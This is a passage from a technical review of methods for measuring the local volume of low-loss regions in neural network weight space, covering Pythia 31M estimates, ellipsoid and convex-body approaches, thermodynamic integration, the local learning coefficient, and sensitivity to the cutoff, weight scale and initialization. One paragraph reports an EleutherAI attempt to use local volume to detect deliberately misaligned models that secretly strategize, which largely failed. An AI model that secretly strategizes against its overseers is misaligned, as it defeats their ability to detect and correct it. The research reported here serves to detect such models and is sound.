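Dividing the Pythia figure of 360 million orders of magnitude by the model's 31 million weights gives about 11.6 per weight, or 39 bits, compared with 32 bits for an ordinary computer number. This calculation is not in the paper. EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* release stores the weights in half precision, at 16 bits each, so a file of about 62 megabytes specifies the network exactly. The description length for merely getting close to the network is more than twice the size of that file.

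One reason is that the estimate is only a lower bound on the probability, so 39 bits is an upper bound on the length. The bound could be very loose because the test text uses only a fraction of the vocabulary. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* page, which covers the whole family, lists Pythia 31M with a width of 256 and only 4,739,072 weights outside its vocabulary tables. The other 26 million or so weights form two tables, each with a row of 256 weights for every one of about 50,000 tokens. The test text has 10,926 tokens, so it never uses at least 39,000 rows of the input table. Like the weights attached to blank pixels, the ten million weights in these rows can take any value, so they should not lower the probability. However, a ray in a random direction changes them together with all the others, and it stops as soon as the weights that matter have moved too far. If the estimate treats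 each unused weight as lowering the probability by as much as the average weight does, this alone makes it too low by more than 100 million orders of magnitude.

The other reason is that trained weights may lie far from typical initial values. Suppose that all weights start with the same standard deviation σ and that the region is a small ball. The cost per weight in nats is then approximately

−(ln P)/n ≈ ln(1/s) + m/2 − 1/2.

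Here s is the typical change in a weight at the edge of the region, in units of σ, and m is the average squared trained weight, in units of σ². At initialization m is 1, and only the width of the region matters.

For Pythia 31M the left side is about 26.7. If m were still 1, the region would end at weight changes of about 3 trillionths of σ. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, changes that small would leave almost every weight unchanged, so the search could not have found an edge there. A large m is much more plausible. If the edge lies at changes of 1% of σ, m is about 45 and the trained weights have a root-mean-square size of 6.7σ. A small share of very large weights would be enough to raise m this much. In this example, more than 80% of the description length comes from the network's distance from typical initial values, and the rest from the smallness of the region. A wider Gaussian, matched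 to the trained weights, would describe the same ball in about 9 bits per weight.

So 39 bits per weight is possible even with a correct probability, but it is a poor measure of what the network has learned. Direct measurements of storage give much lower figures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and increased the amount of data until the models could store no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight from experiments with invented biographies. These experiments measure information about the data, whereas a description of the weights also includes details that come from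 the random starting point, so the figures need not agree. But they differ by a factor of more than ten, which is a reason not to treat the 1.2 billion bits as Pythia's information content.

Scherlis and Belrose give the lower bound more prominence in the second version of their paper (April 2025) than in the first (January 2025). In the first version, they derive the bound in the main text and call the plain estimate an approximate lower bound. In the second, they give the bound its own appendix, call it "very confident", and add an ellipsoid example in which nearly all samples fall short by a similar amount. They also move much of the argument about how volume might influence training into the appendices.

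### Local volume during training

As a network learns, its description should get longer and its local volume smaller. Scherlis and Belrose found this in Pythia 31M, whose local volume dropped rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. Estimates made with the preconditioner were modestly larger than those made without it, but followed a parallel path. They also found that an image classifier trained to generalize badly ended with a smaller local volume than an ordinary one.

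The probability can decline even if the region doesn't shrink. If the typical size of the weights grows from σ to 2σ and the region keeps its dimensions, the formula above implies that the log-probability falls by 1.5 nats per weight, or about 20 million orders of magnitude in total for a network of this size. Training that only enlarged the weights would therefore look like an increase in complexity.

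A test that doesn't involve the initialization distribution provides better evidence that descriptions lengthen. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited number of values, and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This number generally increased during training, so later checkpoints needed more bits per weight. They left out checkpoints after step 90,000 because training appeared to become unstable, and their tolerance was far looser than 0.01 nats. The result supports the direction of the Pythia curve but provides little evidence about its size.

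Researchers have not yet learned much else from falling volume. EleutherAI measured the local volume around small networks as they learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The volume generally fell during training, but it was similar for networks with ReLU and GELU activation functions, even though more of the GELU networks went on to generalize.

EleutherAI also tried to use local volume to detect misaligned models, reasoning that small changes to the weights should disrupt a model more if it is secretly strategizing. On a benchmark, deliberately misaligned models were if anything slightly less sensitive to such changes than aligned ones. In a second test, the researchers computed a local volume for each input and flagged inputs with small volumes as anomalous. This method scored 0.38, where random guessing scores 0.5 and the best method based on the model's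 internal activations scored 0.76. The researchers said they had no plans to continue this line of research.

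## Ellipsoids, convex bodies and chains of nested regions

Sampling random directions gives only a lower bound on a network's local volume. Statisticians, computer scientists and physicists have other methods for measuring a region in many dimensions. Some of these methods avoid the underestimate, but they either assume a simpler shape or need far more computation.

### The ellipsoid approximation

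The quickest alternative treats the region as an ellipsoid. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian. Multiplying the half-axes √(2ε/λ) together, and the result by ω_n, gives the volume:

V ≈ ω_n · (2ε)^(n/2) / √det H.

Here ε is again the permitted rise in the loss. For a truly quadratic loss the formula is exact, however unequal the half-axes are.

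But a single direction with zero curvature makes the determinant zero and the volume infinite. If a curvature is negative, the quadratic region is unbounded in that direction and the formula does not apply. Trained networks have both problems. In *Entropy-SGD*, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) computed the curvatures of a digit classifier with about 47,000 weights. The largest was almost 40, about 94% were below 0.0001 in magnitude, and the most negative was −0.46.

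With ε = 0.01, a curvature of 40 gives a half-axis of 0.02, and a curvature of 0.0001 gives 14. There is little reason to trust a quadratic approximation that far from the anchor, yet nearly all the estimated volume depends on the approximation holding there. Dividing the roughly 44,000 tiny curvatures by 100 would multiply the volume by about 10^44,000. Adding a small constant to every curvature keeps the result finite, but the result then depends heavily on that constant.

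### Measuring a convex body

Computer scientists have studied volume estimation most thoroughly for convex bodies, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. In the standard version of the problem, an algorithm is given a small ball inside the body and a large ball that surrounds it. Beyond that, it can only test whether a point is inside the body.

Any deterministic algorithm that tests only polynomially many points can be wrong about a convex body's volume by a factor exponential in the dimension (Zhang, 2026, *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation*). To see why, following an argument due to György Elekes, suppose the algorithm tests m points in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and finds them all inside the body, while every point it tests beyond the ball is outside the body. The body could be the whole ball or just the smallest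 convex set containing the m points. That set is covered by m smaller balls, each having as its diameter the line from the large ball's centre to one of the points. The smaller balls have radius at most ½, so the set fills at most m/2^n of the large ball. After a billion tests in 1,000 dimensions, the two possible volumes still differ by a factor of at least 10^292.

A deterministic algorithm repeats the same tests whenever it gets the same answers, so an opponent can construct the small body in advance. The opponent can't predict random tests, and almost any random point in the ball would fall outside the small body and so distinguish it from the ball. Some restricted families of bodies do have efficient deterministic algorithms. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (2026) gives one for cubes cut by a fixed number of constraints of a certain form.

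Random points dropped into the large ball would still be a hopeless way to measure the small body, since none would ever hit it. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan solved this in 1989 with a chain of nested bodies. The chain starts from the small inner ball, K₀. Each later body K_i is the part of K that lies within a slightly larger ball, until the last one, K_m, is K itself. The volume is then

V(K) = V(K₀) · V(K₁)/V(K₀) · … · V(K_m)/V(K_(m−1)).

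If the radius grows by a factor of 2^(1/n) at each step, no body has more than twice the volume of the one before. A random point in K_i therefore has at least a 50% chance of lying in K_(i−1), and the fraction of sampled points that do is an estimate of the ratio of the two volumes. In 1,000 dimensions, with an outer ball a thousand times as wide as the inner one, the chain has about 10,000 steps. The errors in the ratios partly cancel, so about 2,000 independent points per step would typically give the volume to within a factor of ten.

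The points come from a random walk. One version, the ball walk, repeatedly picks a random point within a short distance of its current position, moves there if the point is inside the body, and otherwise stays put. After enough steps, its position is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the body.

How many steps this takes depends on whether the body has bottlenecks. A narrow passage between two large chambers would delay the walk for a very long time, but a convex body has no such passage once it has been stretched to have the same spread in every direction. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995 makes this precise: any surface that divides such a body has an area of at least a constant times the volume of the smaller part, and the same constant works in every dimension. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec completed the proof in October 2026 in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits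 conjecture*, and credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas. The result implies that the ball walk needs about n² steps per point in such a body if its starting distribution is close to uniform.

The whole calculation now takes far fewer steps than it first did. Jia, Laddha and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*, list about n²³ steps for the original algorithm, n⁵ for the best one in 1997 and n⁴ in 2003. Liu, Stepin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding*, reach about n³ for any convex body at a fixed accuracy, and cite a proof that no algorithm can use fewer than about n².

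The number of tests grows polynomially with the number of weights, n, but networks have many weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, n³ is about 10^11 for the 4,810-weight digit network that Scherlis and Belrose studied and 3 × 10^22 for Pythia 31M, and each test requires running the network on the data. Even n² would be about 10^15 for Pythia. However, the lower bound assumes the worst possible body and an algorithm that uses only whether each tested point is inside or outside, whereas one can also compute a network's gradients.

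### Regions that are not convex

A larger obstacle is that low-loss regions are generally not convex, because rescaling between layers makes them curved. In the two-weight example from Fan and colleagues, the region contains all points whose product w₁w₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have a product of 1, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of 1.56 and so is outside the region. The star domain around (1, 1) isn't convex either, because it contains both points but not their midpoint. The straight lines from (1, 1) to the two points stay inside the region.

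Shrinking a star domain towards its anchor gives a smaller copy that lies inside the original, so each body in the chain still has at most twice the volume of the previous one. But the random walk loses its guarantee. A star domain could consist of two long cones that meet only in a tiny ball around the anchor, and a walk in one cone would almost never enter the other.

If only the weights of the last layer vary, the standard classification loss is a convex function of them, so the settings below the cutoff form a convex slice of the region. The theorems apply to this slice, but we can infer little about the volume of the whole region from the volume of a slice with fewer dimensions. A full-dimensional convex body inside the region would give a lower bound on the region's volume, but this bound is not guaranteed to be better than the one from random directions.

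### Random walks on springs

Physicists who study jammed packings have had to measure the volumes of non-convex regions. A jammed packing is a set of soft spheres or disks squeezed into a box until they are stuck. The physicists want to know how many stable arrangements exist, but there are far too many to list. Every starting arrangement relaxes into a stable one, and all the starting arrangements that relax into the same one form its basin of attraction. The number of basins is therefore the total volume of possible arrangements divided by the average volume of a basin.

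Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, measured individual basins with a random walk tied to the minimum by an imaginary spring. Write u for the distance from the minimum and k for the stiffness of the spring. The walk stays inside the region and visits each point with a frequency proportional to e^(−ku²/2). Its normalizing constant is

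Q(k) = ∫ e^(−ku²/2) dx, taken over the region.

Without a spring, k is 0 and Q is the volume. With a very stiff spring, almost the whole bell curve fits inside the region, and Q(k) is close to (2π/k)^(n/2). The derivative of ln Q with respect to k is minus half the average of u², so

ln V = ln Q(k_max) + ½ ∫ ⟨u²⟩_k dk, integrated from 0 to k_max,

where ⟨u²⟩_k is the average squared distance at stiffness k. This is thermodynamic integration. A computer runs the walk at a series of stiffnesses, records the averages and adds them up. The most recent algorithms for convex bodies use the same family of bell curves in place of nested bodies, starting with a narrow one and gradually widening it.

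Unlike the random-directions method, this one has no measurement that depends on a rare event. In the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with half-axes 1 and 3, u² averages about 5 over a walk without a spring, and its value at typical positions differs from that average by only about 0.2. If all the averages along the way were 1% too low, the estimated volume would be too small by 3 or 4 orders of magnitude, whereas the estimate from 3,000 random directions is too small by 85.

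Xu and colleagues checked their results on packings of 8 to 16 disks. The smallest of these systems have so few stable arrangements that up to 100 million random starts found essentially all of them. How often the starts ended in each basin matched its calculated volume. Martiniani and colleagues later pooled the samples from all the springs with a statistical method called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, which also gives an error estimate. The resulting volumes agreed very well with those from thermodynamic integration.

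In tests on cubes, Casiulis and Martiniani (2022), in *When you can't count, sample!*, kept the pooled method's error below 10% in 500 dimensions, whereas dropping 100 million random points into the surrounding ball failed at 30. They let walks with stiff and loose springs swap positions so that none stays trapped in a distant arm of the region. They argue that a single walk in a cube would need exponentially long to get from one corner to another, but this conflicts with the theory of convex bodies. A walk in a cube can change one coordinate at a time and never has to pass through the centre. Walks can get trapped in regions with narrow arms, however, so a cube is a rather gentle test.

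It is also harder to tell whether a point belongs to a basin of attraction than to a low-loss region. For a basin, the computer has to follow the path of steepest descent from the point, and most researchers have used faster optimizers instead. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, found that with more than about 64 particles these optimizers practically never end in the right basin, and concluded that most earlier studies probably assigned every point to the wrong one. For a low-loss region, one evaluation of the loss shows whether a point is below the cutoff, so a measurement would take less computation and be less prone to error.

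### Local entropy

Machine-learning researchers already use a close relative of Q(k). Chaudhari and colleagues define the local entropy of a network with weights θ as

F(θ, γ) = ln ∫ exp(−L(θ′) − (γ/2)·|θ′ − θ|²) dθ′.

Here γ plays the part of the spring's stiffness, and the loss replaces the hard edge. Every weight setting θ′ counts, but it counts less if its loss is high or if it is far from θ. Local entropy is thus the logarithm of a smoothed local volume. If the loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ, the integral gives

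F = −L(θ) + (n/2)·ln 2π − ½ Σ ln(λ_i + γ).

The last term is the logarithm of 1/√det H with γ added to every curvature. This keeps the integral finite even when some directions are flat or have slightly negative curvature, as long as γ exceeds the size of the negative curvatures. However, the result depends strongly on γ. For the classifier with 44,000 nearly flat directions, lowering γ from 100 to 1 would raise the integral by at least 44,000 orders of magnitude.

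The smoothing can also blur the difference between good and bad networks. Chaudhari and colleagues use the average loss per example, which is 2.3 for a network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes. Such a network still gets a tenth of the weight of a perfect one at the same distance, which is a trivial penalty when volumes differ by thousands of orders of magnitude. Multiplying the loss by a large constant would bring the measure closer to a volume with a sharp cutoff.

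The idea came from work by Baldassi and colleagues on shallow networks whose weights take only discrete values. They found exponentially many isolated solutions and a few dense clusters, which generalize well and which efficient algorithms can reach. In those simple models, they could estimate local entropy by belief propagation, a method that passes probabilities between connected variables. For larger networks with continuous weights, Chaudhari and colleagues estimate only its gradient,

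∇F = γ·(⟨θ′⟩ − θ),

where ⟨θ′⟩ is the weighted average of the settings around θ. Training on local entropy therefore pulls the network towards the middle of the good settings nearby. They find this average with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. They take only 5 to 20 such steps at a time, which may be enough to steer training but is far too few to measure a volume.

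### A slower check on the network estimates

Scherlis and Belrose suggest combining SGLD with thermodynamic integration to measure local volume more accurately. SGLD would sample the region at each of a series of settings, and thermodynamic integration would combine the results into a volume estimate. They expect this method to be much slower than their estimator, but hope it could serve as a ground truth for judging the estimator.

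Nobody appears to have published such a check on a neural network, although the idea is not new. *Perspective* (2017), a survey of energy landscapes in machine learning, described the physicists' method and its relevance to training with random noise. Five years later, Casiulis and Martiniani still listed neural networks among future applications.

A random walk can follow a curved valley out of the star domain, so it would measure a larger region than the one Scherlis and Belrose define. For a fair comparison, each step would also have to check that the straight line back to the anchor stays in the low-loss region. The result would also not be a safe lower bound, because although the estimate is too small when the walk never finds a distant arm of the region, it is too large when the walk gets stuck in one.

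Computing time alone probably doesn't explain the gap for small networks. By the scaling that Casiulis and Martiniani derive for cubes, the 4,810-weight digit network would need about 2,000 evenly spaced springs, and fewer with better spacing. At 500,000 steps per spring, as in their tests, that is about a billion evaluations of a very small network, which ordinary hardware can handle. It is unknown whether 500,000 steps would be enough to explore a real low-loss region.

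## How the cutoff, the weight scale and the initialization change the answer

Even an exact measurement of local volume would depend on the choice of cutoff, weight units, initialization distribution and data on which to compare behavior, none of which reflects how well a network works. The volume hypothesis concerns which regions are larger, so a choice that changes all volumes by the same factor does little harm. But each of these choices can also change the ranking, and some do so easily.

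### The cutoff

If the loss is quadratic and zero at the anchor, every half-axis of the region is proportional to √ε, where ε is the cutoff. The volume is proportional to the product of all n half-axes:

V ∝ (√ε)^n = ε^(n/2).

Making the cutoff ten times stricter lowers the estimated probability by n/2 orders of magnitude, where n is the number of weights. For Pythia 31M that is about 15.5 million orders of magnitude, so moving the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.001 nats would lower the estimate from 1 in 10^360,000,000 to about 1 in 10^375,000,000. The estimate for another network with the same number of weights would fall by the same factor, so their ratio would not change.

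Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff on Pythia 31M and found a slope consistent with n/2. They got a similar result for ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, at cutoffs from 10^−5 to 10^−2 nats. The method fails outside a certain range of cutoffs. At 10 nats or more on Pythia, estimates with the preconditioner are smaller than estimates without it, and on ConvNeXt this happens at lower cutoffs.

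At a strict cutoff near 10^−6 nats, the estimated volume of a poisoned ConvNeXt (one trained to fit the training data but fail on other examples) drops sharply. Scherlis and Belrose traced this drop to rounding errors that stop the binary search from converging. A measurement at that cutoff alone would have looked like strong evidence that the poisoned network has a smaller region.

Fan and colleagues repeated their measurements with cutoffs ten times stricter and saw the same trends, but the effects differed in size. In their digit classifier, the largest radius shrinks as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent of −0.18 at a cutoff of 0.1 and −0.26 at a cutoff of 0.01. That network has 235,146 weights, so ten times as much data shrinks the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude at the looser cutoff and 62,000 at the stricter one.

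One possible reason is that trained networks still have some loss. If the anchor's loss is L₀, the loss can rise by only ε − L₀ before it reaches the cutoff, and the volume of a quadratic region is proportional to (ε − L₀)^(n/2). If two networks of this size have the same curvatures but losses of 0.001 and 0.005, the one with the lower loss has the larger volume, by 2,100 orders of magnitude at a cutoff of 0.1 and by 30,000 at a cutoff of 0.01.

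Changing the cutoff can reverse which of the two networks has the larger volume. Suppose the second network's region would be 3% wider in every direction if both losses were zero, which would make its volume 3,000 orders of magnitude larger. Then the second network has the larger volume at a cutoff of 0.1, but the first does at 0.01. Setting the cutoff relative to the anchor's loss avoids this problem, as does setting it on KL divergence, which is always zero at the anchor.

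Fan and colleagues found that the cutoff could change which region appeared larger on the swiss roll, a toy problem in which a network classifies points arranged in spirals. The regions they compared there had similar radii. For photographs and modular arithmetic, the radii differed so much that the researchers saw no danger of mistaking the smaller region for the larger.

### The local learning coefficient

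One way to avoid choosing a cutoff is to measure how fast the volume shrinks as the cutoff approaches zero. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define this rate using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Close to a minimum,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m a whole number, usually of minor importance. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). When m is 1, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to describe the network when the tolerated error is halved.

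*From Global to Local* (2025) illustrates how λ depends on the shape of the minimum. λ equals n/2 when every direction has some curvature, and is smaller at degenerate minima, where the Hessian's determinant is zero. For example, λ is 1 for the loss w₁² + w₂² and 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes.

When the volumes of two low-loss regions scale with different exponents, the larger region can become the smaller one as the cutoff shrinks. For example, let both weights range from −1 to 1. At a cutoff of 0.01, the low-loss region has an area of 3.14 for the gentle bowl 0.01·(w₁² + w₂²) and 2.13 for w₁²w₂⁴. At a cutoff of 0.0001, the areas are 0.03 and 0.76.

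In trained networks, the estimated LLC is far below n/2. Lau and colleagues report values of around 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, for which n/2 is about 932,000. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that making the cutoff ten times stricter shrinks the low-loss region's volume by about 1,000 orders of magnitude rather than 932,000.

Scherlis and Belrose noticed that their slope of n/2 conflicts with such results. They suggest that KL divergence has fewer flat directions than the training loss, or that the Gaussian measure limits how much those directions contribute. Neither explanation is convincing for Pythia. At least ten million of its weights belong to tokens that never appear in the test text, so they affect neither the KL divergence nor the loss. The Gaussian can't change the exponent either, since Lau and colleagues show that any smooth initialization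 density that is positive at the anchor affects only the constant. The true exponent is therefore at most about 10.5 million, half the number of remaining weights, while the measured slope is about 15.5 million.

The estimator provides a simpler explanation. A random direction always has some component along the steep directions. If the loss is quadratic, the radius in that direction is proportional to √ε, and r^n is proportional to ε^(n/2), however many flat directions there are. If 500 of a network's 1,000 weights have no effect, the true probability falls as ε^250, but estimates from random directions fall as ε^500. Each tenfold reduction in the cutoff then adds 250 orders of magnitude to the underestimate, and for Pythia it would add at least five million orders of magnitude. The method may therefore be the reason two networks keep their ranking across many cutoffs, so a stable ranking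 is weak evidence about their true volumes.

The star-domain restriction also raises the exponent. In the two-weight network whose output depends only on w₁w₂, let the loss be the squared error of that product. Tightening the tolerance on the product from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the cutoff 100 times stricter and the strip of good weights ten times narrower. The strip's area within a fixed distance of the anchor falls by about a factor of ten. The star domain's area falls from 0.68 to 0.022, a factor of 31, because straight lines from the anchor also leave the narrower strip sooner. As the cutoff shrinks, the exponent approaches 1/2 for the whole strip and 3/4 for the star domain.

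Estimating the LLC brings back some of the arbitrariness that its definition removes. Lau and colleagues use a random walk on a spring, much like the one used for local entropy, and compute

λ̂ = Nβ · (average loss along the walk − loss at the anchor), with β = 1/ln N,

where N is the number of training examples. The walk visits weights w with a frequency proportional to exp(−Nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − θ|²), where γ is the stiffness of the spring. For a quadratic loss with curvatures h_i, this gives

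λ̂ = ½ Σ h_i / (h_i + γ/(Nβ)).

In the quadratic approximation, a direction adds one half to the LLC if its curvature is far above γ/(Nβ), and almost nothing if it is far below. For the digit classifier, N was 60,000 and γ was 100, which puts the threshold at about 0.018. An LLC of 1,000 therefore means that about 2,000 directions have curvature above 0.018. With γ = 1, the value used for a larger image classifier, the threshold on the digits would be a hundred times lower and more directions would count toward the LLC.

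The definition also requires choosing the size of the neighborhood around the anchor, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. A neighborhood's coefficient is the smallest coefficient of any point in it, so enlarging the neighborhood lowers the value if it then includes a more degenerate minimum.

Still, there is good evidence that the estimates measure something real. Lau and colleagues tested them on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because theory gives the exact values for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Nobody knows the true values for ordinary networks, but Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates for Pythia models with how coarsely the weights could be rounded. Over long stretches of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated LLC (R² = 0.98). Their theory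 predicts that the logarithm of that number rises linearly instead, but the two relations are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The main limitations they name are sensitivity to the settings of the random walk and a likely gap between estimated and true values.

### The scale of the weights

Dinh and colleagues showed that multiplying one layer of a rectified network by α and dividing the next by α leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the curvatures of the loss within the first layer by α². A small enough α makes the minimum arbitrarily sharp. Every network that generalizes well therefore has an equivalent that generalizes equally well but scores very badly on any measure based on the largest curvature.

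Local volume seems more robust in a small example from Fan and colleagues. They place the anchor of their two-weight network at w₁ = b and w₂ = 1/b. As b changes, the star domain stretches in one direction and narrows in the other, but its area stays the same. They say it is unclear whether this holds more generally.

It holds only if the two layers have equally many weights. Rescaling is a linear map, so it turns straight lines into straight lines. It also leaves the loss unchanged, so it turns the star domain around the original network into the star domain around the rescaled one. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the map stretches n₁ dimensions by α and shrinks n₂ dimensions by the same factor. The volume changes by the map's determinant:

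V_new / V_old = α^n₁ · α^(−n₂) = α^(n₁ − n₂).

In the two-weight network, n₁ and n₂ are both 1, so the factor is 1. In the digit classifier that Fan and colleagues use, the first layer connects 784 pixels to 256 units and has 200,704 weights, and the next layer has 32,768. With α = 2, the volume grows by a factor of 2^167,936, or about 50,554 orders of magnitude, while the network's function stays the same. With α = 1.01, it grows by about 726 orders of magnitude. If the first layer has biases, they must also be multiplied by α, so they add slightly to n₁.

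These numbers are large compared with the effects researchers want to measure. With ordinary distances, the radius in this classifier is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.086, so ten times as much data reduces the volume by about 20,000 orders of magnitude. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the volume by two and a half times as many orders of magnitude.

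Under the initialization distribution, the same rescaling can have the opposite effect. Suppose the trained weights are still about the same size as at initialization and the region is small. Doubling the first layer lowers its Gaussian density by about 131,000 orders of magnitude, and halving the second layer raises its density by about 5,000. Even with its larger volume, the rescaled network's probability is about 75,000 orders of magnitude lower than the original's, although the two networks compute the same function. They also lie in the same connected low-loss region, because gradually changing α turns one into the other without changing the loss. Their estimates differ because each covers only the part of the region that straight lines from its anchor can reach.

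Whether this distorts real comparisons depends on how much the balance between layers varies among trained networks. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) describes how, under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the sum of squared weights entering each hidden unit minus the sum of squared weights leaving it stays constant. Networks that start from the same distribution would therefore keep a similar balance. Real training takes finite steps and often uses optimizers such as AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight and shrinks the weights, so the balance can drift. Comparisons between networks trained in different ways or for different lengths of time are the most susceptible to distortion.

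Rescaling moves a network to another point in the same space, but one can also change the coordinates of the space. If a program stores a positive weight as its logarithm, the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 20 have the same length, although the second is ten times as long in the original units. Dinh and colleagues construct coordinate changes that act only near a chosen minimum and can rearrange the sharpness ranking of any finite number of minima.

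*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces this problem to an unstated metric, the rule that assigns lengths and volumes in parameter space. If researchers state the metric and convert it whenever they change coordinates, volumes stay the same. They still have to choose a starting metric, and the paper leaves symmetries such as rescaling to future work. A probability distribution over networks also solves the coordinate problem, because the chance that a random network falls in a region doesn't depend on how a program stores its weights.

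Neither kind of change affects the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor between two fixed limits, which affects the constant c but not the exponent. They also rescaled two layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimate each time. But they set the walk's preconditioner by hand to match the known rescaling factor α, so the experiment doesn't show that estimates stay the same under rescaling in ordinary use.

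This invariance has a drawback, because the constants can matter more than the exponents at any cutoff a computer can use. Suppose the constants of two networks differ by 50,554 orders of magnitude, as in the layer example, and their LLCs differ by 100. If the network with the smaller constant also has the smaller LLC, it would have the larger volume only at cutoffs below about 10^−505. A ranking by LLC may therefore give no information about which region is larger at a cutoff of 0.01.

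### Filter normalization

Fan and colleagues deal with rescaling by using filter normalization, which Li and colleagues devised for plotting loss landscapes. They draw a random number for each weight and multiply it by the norm (the root of the sum of squares) of the layer or convolutional filter that the weight belongs to, so that layers and filters with larger norms take larger steps. Multiplying by the size of the individual weight would not work well, because a weight of exactly zero would never move and the loss would look perfectly flat in that direction.

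Write f_i for the norm that applies to weight i. Measuring distances in normalized steps means dividing each coordinate by its f_i, so the resulting volume is

V_normalized = V / (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_n).

If the rescaling multiplies the ordinary volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), it multiplies the product of the layer norms by the same factor. The factors cancel, so both versions of the network have the same normalized volume.

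The cancellation is complete only when the rescaling applies to entire layers. One can also rescale a single hidden unit by multiplying its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α. In the digit classifier, each unit has 784 incoming and 128 outgoing weights, so α = 2 changes the ordinary volume by 197 orders of magnitude. The layer norms don't fully cancel this change because they also depend on all the other weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) raises this objection to flatness measures in general and describes the problem as unsolved.

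Normalization also makes the volume relative to the size of the network's own weights, which gives each network its own unit of volume. If all 235,146 weights of the digit classifier doubled and the region kept its dimensions, the normalized volume would drop by about 71,000 orders of magnitude. The volume hypothesis concerns how much of one common space each kind of solution occupies, but volumes in different units cannot be added up or read as shares of that space.

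If r is the ordinary length of each step, averaging r^n gives neither the ordinary nor the normalized volume, because the normalized directions are not uniformly distributed. Importance sampling would correct for this by dividing by |v|^n, as the preconditioned estimator does, but the formula Fan and colleagues use does not include this correction.

The main trends remain without normalization, although the results vary more from run to run. But the exponent for the digit classifier changes from −0.18 to −0.086, so over half of the apparent shrinkage depends on the normalization. Larger datasets might lead to larger weights, which would make the normalized region look smaller even if the unnormalized region hardly changed. Weight norms growing by 25% with each tenfold increase in data would be enough to explain the difference.

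### The initialization distribution

Measuring a region's probability under the initialization distribution gives all networks a common unit, but the answer then depends on the width of that distribution. For a small region of volume V around an anchor θ, and a Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every weight,

P ≈ V · (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−|θ|² / (2σ²)).

Doubling σ has two opposing effects. It spreads the probability over a larger space, which divides the density by 2^n, and it makes large weights less unusual. With m again standing for the average squared trained weight in units of the original σ², the net effect is

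ln(P_new / P_old) = n · (3m/8 − ln 2).

The two effects balance when m is about 1.85, where the trained weights have a root-mean-square size of 1.36σ. A wider Gaussian makes the region less probable when m is below this value and more probable when m is above it.

For a network with 31 million weights and m = 1, doubling σ would lower the probability by about 4 million orders of magnitude. For Pythia 31M, m is probably much larger. It is about 45 in the example where the region ends at weight changes of 1% of σ, and doubling σ would then raise the probability from 1 in 10^360,000,000 to about 1 in 10^140,000,000. No other choice in this section changes the Pythia figure nearly as much.

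The ranking can also change, because a wider Gaussian favors networks with larger weights. For example, suppose two networks have a million weights each, and the first has a region 10% wider in every direction, so its volume is larger by 41,393 orders of magnitude. If its m is 1.5 and the second network's is 1, the larger weights reduce its relative probability by 108,574 orders, and the second is more probable by about 67,000 orders. Doubling σ cuts that reduction to a quarter, which makes the first network more probable by about 14,000 orders. The ranking approaches a ranking by ordinary volume as the Gaussian widens, while with a narrow Gaussian it depends mostly on the sizes of the weights.

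EleutherAI's alternative is to centre the Gaussian on the anchor. Doubling σ would then divide the probability of every small region by 2^n, so networks of equal size would keep the same ranking by probability, but the result would no longer be the chance of drawing the network. Developers choose the actual initialization distribution mainly to make training work, so a claim that good networks are more probable holds for a particular way of initializing them.

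### The data used to check behavior

A low-loss region depends on which examples are used to compute the average loss, and a KL region depends on which inputs are used to compare the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose mostly used data held out from training, such as 773 images for the small digit network and 1,024 photographs for ConvNeXt. When they repeated the ConvNeXt measurement on the clean part of its training data, the poisoned network still had a smaller volume.

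A small test set leaves many weights unconstrained. If the Pythia text were long enough to include every token, about ten million weights that can now take any value would have to stay close to their trained values. If each had to stay within 0.01σ of zero, the true probability would fall by about 21 million orders of magnitude. The estimate might barely change, because it may already treat the unused weights much like the others.

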